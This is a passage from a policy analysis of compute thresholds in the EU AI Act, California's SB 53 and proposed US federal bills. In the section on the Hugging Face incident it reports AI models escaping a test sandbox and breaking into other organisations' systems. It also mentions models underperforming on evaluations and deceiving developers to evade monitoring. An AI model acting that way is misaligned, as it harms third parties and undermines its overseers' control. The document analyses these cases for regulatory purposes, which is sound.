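### The Joint Research Centre's studies

The Commission has had expert advice on the threshold since 2025. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), worked with outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six studies in October 2025. The studies informed the guidelines but express their authors' opinions, not the Commission's.

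Lennart Heim, who defended thresholds as an initial filter in a 2024 paper with Koessler, also co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against tracking a fixed level of capability, because gains in algorithmic efficiency make this increasingly difficult. A threshold set relative to the frontier fits Article 3(64) well. The paper also proposes regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups, neither of which Article 51(3) requires.

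According to the study, the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers get more out of long reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and frequent updates to existing models. The study adds that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. That is a good argument for reviewing the threshold on a schedule. It is also a reason not to put much trust in a ranking of models by compute, especially as most developers do not publish the figures.

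In another study from the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose measuring capability directly. They start from existing benchmarks, such as GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions) and HumanEval (programming tasks). Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistical technique called principal components analysis can be used to weight the benchmarks and combine their scores into a general measure of capability. The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model whose combined score reached the resulting threshold would have high-impact capabilities.

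Benchmark scores are much closer to the definition in Article 3(64) than a count of operations, and they would catch a distilled model that performs like a leading one. But they come too late for duties that apply during training, and the study also has to discuss safeguards against providers that make their models underperform. The method also goes out of date quickly, because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once they all score near the top. Hobbhahn and colleagues want to update it every six months, but if each update needed its own delegated act, enacting it would take about that long. The Commission would have to put the general method into the act and find a lawful way to update the list of tests outside it.

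Two further studies concern risks that neither compute nor general capability measures well. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks for specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, though it describes the available benchmarks as still in development. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025) offers a way to measure how widely a model is used, because some harms, such as those from a model's biases, become systemic only when many people use it. Both proposals would be more useful for designating models under Annex XIII than for choosing a new compute threshold.

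### What the Commission and lawmakers did in 2026

The Commission set its priorities for secondary legislation in early February 2026. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had "de-prioritized" several measures, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis, summarising the same document, lists a "compute-threshold review" among the year's priorities and adds that it was unclear whether the de-prioritised measures would have to wait until after 2026. The Commission seems to have planned to review the threshold while leaving the designation criteria in Annex XIII for later. If it had to choose, that order makes sense, since the threshold affects every provider and the criteria matter only for decisions about individual models.

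Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, an article for the regulatory news service MLex, that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to cross 10^25 in the following months. He described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market, and of how that adaptability fits with legal predictability. Predictability matters because a developer plans a large training run months ahead and needs to know whether the model will be in the category when training ends.

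Parliament and Council could have changed the presumption themselves that summer, when they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act to simplify its application and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but it left Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. It replaced parts of Article 97 only to add new delegations on other subjects, and the Commission's power under Article 51(3) kept the same five-year term and objection period.

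This does not mean the legislators decided that 10^25 is still right. They had already given the Commission the job of updating the number, and the recitals present the regulation as a set of targeted fixes for implementation problems. But the legislators could also have added a review date or indicated which way the number should move, and they did neither.

The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider that trained a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP now risks a fine if it neither meets the systemic-risk duties nor persuades the Commission to exempt the model.

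Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. If the Commission raised the threshold before then, the presumption would stop covering some of these models before their providers had to meet the extra duties. On the timetable above, a delegated act begun in December 2026 would arrive just in time if neither Parliament nor Council extended the objection period, and about a month too late if either did.

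## California's annual review of the SB 53 definitions

No official in California can change the state's compute threshold. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, SB 53's revision provision, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether and how to update three of the law's definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027. The reports go to the Legislature, which can adopt, rewrite or ignore the recommendations.

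The department mainly approves and oversees the state's information technology projects. It has little to do with the day-to-day running of SB 53, since the Attorney General enforces the law and the Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of safety incidents. This may make the department a more neutral adviser, but it also means the department depends on others for much of its evidence.

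### The definitions under review

The three definitions are "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (one with annual revenue above $500 million), and all of them depend on the 10^26 figure.

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to cross the threshold. If a company downloads a finished model that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24, the model is still above the threshold. But the company has used only a hundredth of the required compute, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer.

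Under the definition, a company that "has trained" one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer indefinitely, even if it has since fallen far behind its rivals. The department could recommend correcting this, for example by counting only models from the past two years.

Section 22757.14 is clearer than the AI Act about what an update should achieve. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to the well-resourced ones among them. In effect, this is a threshold set relative to the frontier. In the law's findings, the Legislature calls for legislation that tracks the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, which supports this reading. Another finding states that if those companies' models become dangerous, "additional legislation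 may be needed at that time". The Legislature thus kept that problem largely separate from the annual review.

On this reading, the threshold should generally rise with the largest training runs. If leading models take the 10^27 operations that David Sacks estimated, a model just above California's threshold has used about a tenth of the leaders' compute. It is debatable whether such a model is at the frontier, and that will be harder to argue if the leaders' training runs keep growing. But a model can also be at the frontier because of its capabilities. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations matched the leaders, the department could recommend a lower threshold or an additional criterion to include it.

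The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection instead cited gains in training efficiency, a reason to lower the number, in its September 2025 analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). This is an argument for a constant-capability threshold, but the department should give it less weight than the language about the frontier, which is in the statute and not just in a committee analysis. The committee also expected that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of just a new number.

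### The five factors

The department must consider five factors, of which federal law constrains it most. It has to consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The summary of the July 2025 draft in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) includes the comparison but not the duty to align.

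Congress has not adopted such a definition, so the duty to align will probably have no effect on the first review. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^27, it would fit SB 53's aim of covering the frontier, and the department would have to recommend a tenfold increase. A federal threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has proposed, would be about a hundredth of the compute that Sacks attributes to leading models. The department could reasonably object that this threshold would cover companies behind the frontier, though the objection would be weaker if the federal definition also exempted smaller companies. In either case, California's threshold would stay the same until the Legislature voted, unless federal law overrode it.

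The European threshold matters less in the review because the department can consider it alongside other international practice but has no duty to align with it. The department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.

Under the remaining factors, the department should aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that let a company determine before training or release whether the law will cover it, and that outsiders can verify. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group of experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, had already observed that existing thresholds differ in how early a developer can determine them, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them.

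Compute does best on early determination. It is also fairly simple to apply, though the rule for counting later training complicates it. It can confuse people who don't work with it. The statute correctly treats 10^26 as a total number of operations, but both committee analyses describe it as operations "per second", which is a speed. Reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips.

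Compute does worst on verification. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat capability tests, but the results come too late for an early determination. The five factors therefore make it hard for the department to recommend replacing compute with capability tests. Using both would be easier to defend, with compute giving an early answer and tests adding models that the compute threshold misses. This would partly follow the working group's advice to have a way to change the metrics as well as the threshold values.

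### How the power to change the number shrank

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, would have let a state agency change the threshold. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later wrote SB 53. The July 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a newly trained model if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

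A new Frontier Model Division would have replaced the compute figures through regulations by 1 January 2027 and updated them every year after that. Under a later draft from the California Legislature, the regulations would also have needed approval from a new board.

The July version did not let the division change the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation. This would have limited the division's power to lower the threshold, because a newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would have stayed outside the law however far the division reduced the number of operations. The cost condition would also have raised the effective threshold automatically as computing got cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and at half that price it would buy about 2.9 × 10^26.

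Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wrote that adaptability was critical and that any framework must keep pace with the technology. Newsom then set up the working group, and the Legislature tried to put the group's recommendations into law with SB 53.

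The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the compute threshold at 10^26 until 2027, when the Attorney General could replace it by regulation with a new definition of "large developer". According to the committee, the new definition could have used model capabilities or financial resources as well as compute.

But the Attorney General could not have extended the law to developers with fewer resources or those significantly behind the frontier. If such developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report promptly to the Legislature and propose a way to manage it. The enacted law dropped this duty, and no agency now has the specific job of warning the Legislature about dangerous models behind the frontier. The law has only a finding that more legislation may be needed.

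Amendments of 5 September 2025 replaced the Attorney General's power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. The committee's analysis for a hearing six days later lists this among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed mandatory independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

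| Version | Who could change the compute number | How | If nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 draft (vetoed) | Frontier Model Division | Regulation, yearly from 2027 | 10^26 stayed in force |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Regulation, yearly from 2027 | 10^26 stayed in force |
| SB 53, as enacted | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | New statute | 10^26 stays in force |

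It was reasonable to object to the July arrangement, because the Attorney General would have decided whom the law covered and would also have been the only official able to sue them for breaking it. But the Legislature could have solved this by giving the rulemaking power to another agency, as SB 1047 did. Instead, it replaced that power with advisory recommendations, which gave up most of the flexibility that Newsom had asked for in his veto message. *California's SB 53*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, says the recommendations still make the definitions adaptable, but they will do so only if the Legislature acts on them.

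The September amendments also made the 10^26 threshold more important. In the July draft, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations had duties for all its foundation models. The enacted law applies most of those duties only to models that are themselves above the threshold. Suppose a company has a leading model that took 5 × 10^26 operations and a smaller one, trained on the larger model's outputs, that took 3 × 10^25. The July draft would have required the company to publish a transparency report for both, but the enacted law requires one only for the larger model. The law encourages companies to report serious incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

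### How long a change would take

Changing the threshold takes an ordinary bill, which both houses of the Legislature must pass and the governor sign. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

If the department recommended a new number on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature adopted it that year, the change would normally apply from 1 January 2028, the day the department's second report would be due. The Legislature can make an urgent law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house. It can also change the number without waiting for a recommendation, because nothing in section 22757.14 limits its power.

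A delay does more harm when the threshold is too high than when it is too low. A smaller company that crosses the threshold has fairly light duties. Before releasing a frontier model, it has to publish basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It also has to report critical safety incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and respect the law's protections for whistleblowers. A threshold that is too low for a year makes some companies do this paperwork unnecessarily, while one that is too high may leave a dangerous model outside the law completely.

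### The first review

The California Department of Technology collected opinions for its first report through an online form, with a field for each of the three definitions and another for optional comments. It also planned information sessions on how to take part. The department said it would review only input received before 1 June 2026.

The department may publish the responses under the respondents' names, but its page for the review includes no responses, so it does not show whether companies and researchers asked for a higher threshold, a lower one or a different kind of test.

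The department also told people not to include confidential or proprietary information on the form. This rule is sensible for a public consultation, but it makes this one less useful because developers often treat the compute used for their models as confidential. A company could use the form to argue for a new threshold without giving the department the figures it needs to judge which models would cross it.

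As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed no report filed under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The department has until the end of the year to file one.

The consultation closed just before OpenAI disclosed, in July 2026, that its models had attacked another company. In September, Newsom ordered a separate review of the state's AI safety laws. These events made the question of the law's scope much more pressing. The department can take them into account, since section 22757.14 requires it to assess recent evidence, but people who commented through the form could not.

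### Why the Hugging Face incident was out of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing.

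SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident to the state. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has said a recent California review found that the 10^26 threshold alone left such incidents out of scope. The text of SB 53 suggests they were instead left out because the law defines reportable incidents very narrowly.

A frontier developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

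- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth kind of critical safety incident, deception by a model, doesn't require actual harm, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

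KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why OpenAI had no duty to report. The incident caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and it happened while the models were undergoing a safety evaluation, which KQED says the law expressly excludes. The first reason is convincing for the three kinds of incident that require harm. The second is more debatable, because OpenAI was testing whether the models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. A regulator could argue that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased a catastrophic risk.

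Lowering the compute threshold would not have solved this problem. Even if SB 53 covered every model above 10^20 operations, a break-in that injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage would be reportable only if it met the test for deception. Developers rarely publish their compute figures, so one of the models may also have used less than 10^26 operations, but that would only be another reason the incident was out of scope.

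McCandlish most likely meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. The state released it on 18 November 2026. It resulted from the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September, and not from the department's annual review. The order asked the agency to examine at least four possible changes to state law:

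- placing independent verification organisations inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- requiring independent verification of the safety documents that companies file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of critical safety incidents to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model

None of these is about the compute threshold. Under the order, the wider definition should include recently reported incidents "from large frontier developers", which by definition have already crossed 10^26. Newsom evidently thought the problem was which incidents companies have to report rather than which companies the law covers.

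*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting report. According to this summary, the agency recommends more incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to build its own successors. The summary doesn't mention 10^26 or attribute the reporting gap to it, so neither document supports McCandlish's account of what the review found. That account could mean that a compute threshold is not enough to make the right incidents reportable, which is correct, or that a lower threshold would have made the Hugging Face incident reportable, which the statute contradicts.

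The November recommendations could still make the threshold less important. The summary calls for baseline state standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would cover even the smallest start-up, regardless of model size, and depart from SB 53's aim of sparing companies behind the frontier. A more workable version would apply a few basic rules to all companies and reserve expensive duties, such as continuous outside testing, for the most advanced developers. The state would still need a threshold to identify those developers.

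The department's annual review could not have closed the reporting gap, because "critical safety incident" is not among the three definitions it covers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators from January 2027 to put the November recommendations into effect. The department's first report is due at the same time, so the Legislature could change both the incident definition and the compute threshold in one bill.

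### Whom to cover, in California and elsewhere

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that deciding which companies to cover is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence. Frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, while government bodies check what they claim.

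If the law is meant to produce evidence, it should cover the companies most likely to learn something new about the risks. A compute threshold would cover a company that repeats last year's leading training run, even though it may learn little, and miss one that gets unusual abilities out of a much smaller model and may learn a lot. This is a good reason for the department to consider a capability criterion, even though its five factors favour rules that companies can apply before training.

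Other states have followed California but have not always copied its definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international approaches up to June 2026, found continuing disagreement over key definitions and scope.

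New York's bill originally identified large developers differently. The version awaiting the governor's decision in autumn 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Like the cost condition in SB 1047, this test adjusts for cheaper chips without an agency decision, but it does not adjust for better training methods.

California's Department of Technology has no duty to align the definitions with those of New York or Illinois. Section 22757.14 requires it to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules but doesn't mention other states' laws. If one of the three states changes its definition and the others don't, a developer could be covered in one state and exempt in another for the same model.

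## The 2026 proposal for a 10^25 line in US federal law

Two proposals from 2026 would have Congress replace the states' definitions with a single federal one. Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that applies only to large developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would keep California's threshold of 10^26 and let a federal official raise it but not lower it. The proposals' supporters and critics also disagree about how much compute the leading models take to train.

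### Who Anthropic's proposal would cover

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. A developer would have duties under it only if it met both of these conditions:

- it develops AI models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The duties are heavier than those in SB 53. They include a public risk report every six months and regular review by an independent evaluator.

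Most exempt companies are exempt because of the size test. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip time, or 1.4% of $500 million. A company with that much AI revenue can easily afford to train its own model above the compute threshold.

Anthropic bases the criteria on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", so 10^25 is closer to a constant-capability threshold than to one set as a share of the largest training run. In the framework, Anthropic also warns that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests adding a capability threshold if they do. The framework has no comparable passage about raising the number.

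Anthropic's position has changed since 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point". It did warn at the time that some powerful models might fall outside the law.

Unlike SB 53, the framework refers only to "training FLOP" and has no rule on whether post-training counts. It is also unclear how it applies to companies that build on other people's models. If a company fine-tunes a downloaded model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a regulator could decide that the company now develops a model requiring more than 10^25, or that it has done only a tiny fraction of the necessary training. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by basing its test on how much compute the developer itself used.

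### Whether an agency could change the number

Under the framework, a government agency would review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year, with input from industry, academia, government bodies and civil society. The framework doesn't specify whether the agency could then change the criteria. It suggests that agency rules might help to keep "implementation guidance" current, with safeguards against too much discretion, but such guidance would cover how developers carry out their duties, not which developers have them. Legislators could therefore follow the framework and either make the review advisory, as in California, or give the agency power to amend the criteria, as in the EU.

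Politico published a draft bill from Anthropic on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the last edits date from 29 September and that the draft combines the 10^25 threshold with a $500 million revenue test. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language for a small number of congressional offices.

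If the revenue test comes without the framework's alternative test of research spending, a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell would be exempt however much it spent on training.

The draft seems to leave officials little room to adapt. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so Hashim concludes that only Congress could impose stronger rules. Hashim is writing about safety standards, but a lower compute threshold would also be a stronger rule, so by the same reasoning it would need a vote in Congress. This rigidity is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, in which the company wanted regulators to be able to update rules as the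 technology advanced.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino also thought it was probably time to re-evaluate the draft's "risk thresholds". These are the amounts of harm, not compute, that must be at stake before the government can have a model blocked, and they are taken from California law.

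### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic gave the best argument for a threshold below California's. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some of these were at the frontier.

The first part isn't surprising, since developers usually sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their best one. The second part is a problem for a 10^26 rule, because SB 53's main duties don't apply to some models at the frontier. Anthropic is presumably still a frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one of its models crossed 10^26. A rival that had equally capable models but had never crossed 10^26 would have no duties under SB 53.

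But the statement supports a threshold somewhere below 10^26, not necessarily 10^25. McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. If training the frontier Claude models took about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold of 5 × 10^25 would cover them, and 10^25 would be lower than necessary. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would miss them if training took 2 × 10^25.

He also didn't explain how Anthropic counted compute. If its totals leave out reinforcement learning, some of these models may be above 10^26 under SB 53's rule. It would also help to know whether any of these models learned from the outputs of a larger Claude model and, if so, whether the totals include the compute used to generate those outputs.

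The statement also doesn't cover other developers. If OpenAI, Google and xAI all train their best models with well over 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic is an exception, and a capability criterion for unusually efficient models might be better than a tenfold cut in the threshold for everyone. If their best models are also below 10^26, SB 53 is missing much of the frontier. Anthropic could make its evidence much more useful by publishing each model's total training compute and the rule it used to count it. For now, outsiders have to trust a company that is campaigning for the lower threshold, although the disclosure also supports regulating more of Anthropic's own models.

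### Sacks's objection and the reply

David Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected to the 10^25 line on 17 October, the day after the draft became public. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

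He discussed the threshold again on 30 November, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had renewed his call for federal legislation. He argued that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low to single them out. EconoTimes also reports the argument that the rules would help the leading companies, because smaller firms and independent developers would struggle with costs that rich laboratories can absorb.

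Anthropic replies that the proposal applies only to large developers, and that it expects the proposal to burden Anthropic more than most.

The first half of the reply is correct. A startup that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $50 million and spends $100 million on research meets the compute condition but not the size condition, so it has no duties. Independent developers are even further from qualifying. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI as the only companies that currently meet the framework's criteria. There may be more, since Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and the framework isn't limited to American companies, but even 15 companies would fall far short of most of Silicon Valley.

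Sacks did write "eventually", and his claim is more plausible over the longer term. A company with $100 million in AI revenue that doubled its sales every year would pass $500 million in the third year. The inflation adjustment would barely delay this, and 10^25 operations would get cheaper over the same period. If fine-tuning another developer's large model were enough to meet the compute condition, many successful software companies could qualify without training a large model themselves. The simplest fix is to count only the compute a developer uses itself. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would also spare these companies, but it would exempt the frontier models that McCandlish described.

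His argument about costs applies mainly to companies just above the size test. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earned $500 million and 0.1% for one that earned $10 billion. Lighter duties for the smaller company would reduce its disadvantage, whatever the compute threshold.

The second half of the reply is harder to check and deserves less weight. The framework's wording doesn't single out Anthropic, since every covered developer has the same duties. Some duties depend on the number of covered models, because a developer must publish a system card (a document on a model's tests, abilities and limits) for each new one that is materially more capable than its predecessors. If many Claude models lie between 10^25 and 10^26, the lower threshold adds more work for Anthropic than for a rival whose models all exceed 10^26 anyway. But 虎嗅网 points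 out that Anthropic already has many of the necessary procedures and could use them to win government contracts, while a newly covered company would have to build them.

### Whether the frontier is at 10^27 or below 10^26

Sacks and McCandlish may define the frontier differently, which could explain why they seem to contradict each other. Sacks's 10^27 is a round figure for leading models in general, and EconoTimes doesn't tie it to a particular model. McCandlish was talking about one company's models, and he counted some of them as frontier models because of their capabilities.

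Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public information about models and hardware, put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and this one predates the models Sacks and McCandlish were discussing, so it can't directly confirm either claim. But it makes Sacks's figure plausible for the largest models of late 2026, since a training run twice the size would reach 10^27. It also means that not every leading model is below 10^26.

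Epoch also concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. This makes McCandlish's statement more believable, because it would mean that a developer's most capable model is not always the one trained with the most compute. Epoch has much less evidence about Claude because Anthropic publishes so little about its training runs.

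Both claims can therefore be true. The largest training runs may take about 10^27 FLOP while some models of similar ability take less than a tenth of that. Sacks would then be right that 10^25 is far below the largest runs, but his factor of 100 would overstate the gap between the threshold and those other models. For example, a Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have used only nine times the proposed threshold.

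This is a problem for any threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run. A tenth of 10^27 is 10^26, which would still miss some frontier models. A hundredth, or 10^25, would catch them, but also many models well behind the frontier. Anthropic proposes using the lower number and relying on the size test to exempt most of the developers it would otherwise catch by mistake. This works if small companies can't build dangerous models, but if they can, the size test would exempt the developers that the lower number was meant to catch.

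### Coverage under the FRONTIER Act

The main alternative to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines frontier models and frontier developers much as SB 53 does, with the same threshold and nearly the same counting rule. Every frontier developer has to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill counts over the previous 36 months and together with affiliated companies:

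- A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also retain a licensed independent verification organisation for continuing assessment.

These are three-year totals, so the top tier begins at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending per year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that roughly five companies fall in that tier.

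The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft included a revenue threshold in its definition of a frontier developer. *Congress moves at tech pace* had criticised this because a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties under the draft. The FRONTIER Act would give such a laboratory basic duties, but both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would have only those duties.

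The invented developers below show how much the choice of definition matters. The amounts are annual and have stayed the same for three years.

| Developer | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: largest model 2 × 10^25, AI revenue $50 million, research spending $100 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory without products: 2 × 10^26, no revenue, $600 million | Not covered | Covered, lowest tier | Covered, lighter duties |
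| Efficient large company: 6 × 10^25, $5 billion, $3 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Largest companies: 10^27, $20 billion, $15 billion | Covered | Covered, top tier | Covered, full duties |

The proposals differ on the two developers in the middle. Anthropic's would cover the efficient large company, which the other two laws would miss entirely. But it would exempt the laboratory without products, even though that laboratory's model took more than three times as much compute as the company's. If Anthropic's draft also overrode SB 53, the laboratory could lose the transparency and incident-reporting duties it has today.

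### A threshold that officials can only raise

The FRONTIER Act is much clearer than Anthropic's framework about who may change the number. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, "may by regulation increase" the compute and financial thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision with its reasons. A new threshold would need the usual public notice and comment, and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

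The bill sets a sensible test, which is that the thresholds should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, not lower them. If the evidence showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP had become dangerous, the threshold should be lowered under this test, but the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to do it.

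One argument for this restriction is that an official who can only raise the threshold can't extend the law to small companies that Congress meant to leave out. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority in general as "narrow". But mistakes would be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and smaller models then proved dangerous, the bill would give no express power to lower it again. The Under Secretary might try to restore 10^26 by repealing the regulation, but a developer could argue in court that the repeal was itself a decrease.

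McCandlish's statement makes the one-way power look particularly risky. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would already fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition, unless its counting rule pushed some of them over 10^26. The definition also limits the bill's emergency power. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but not a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, because the definition doesn't cover it.

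The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, also used 10^26 and allowed the number to be raised or lowered. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. Such a resolution has to pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature, so lowering the number would be about as hard as passing a new law.

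## How the ways of changing the number compare

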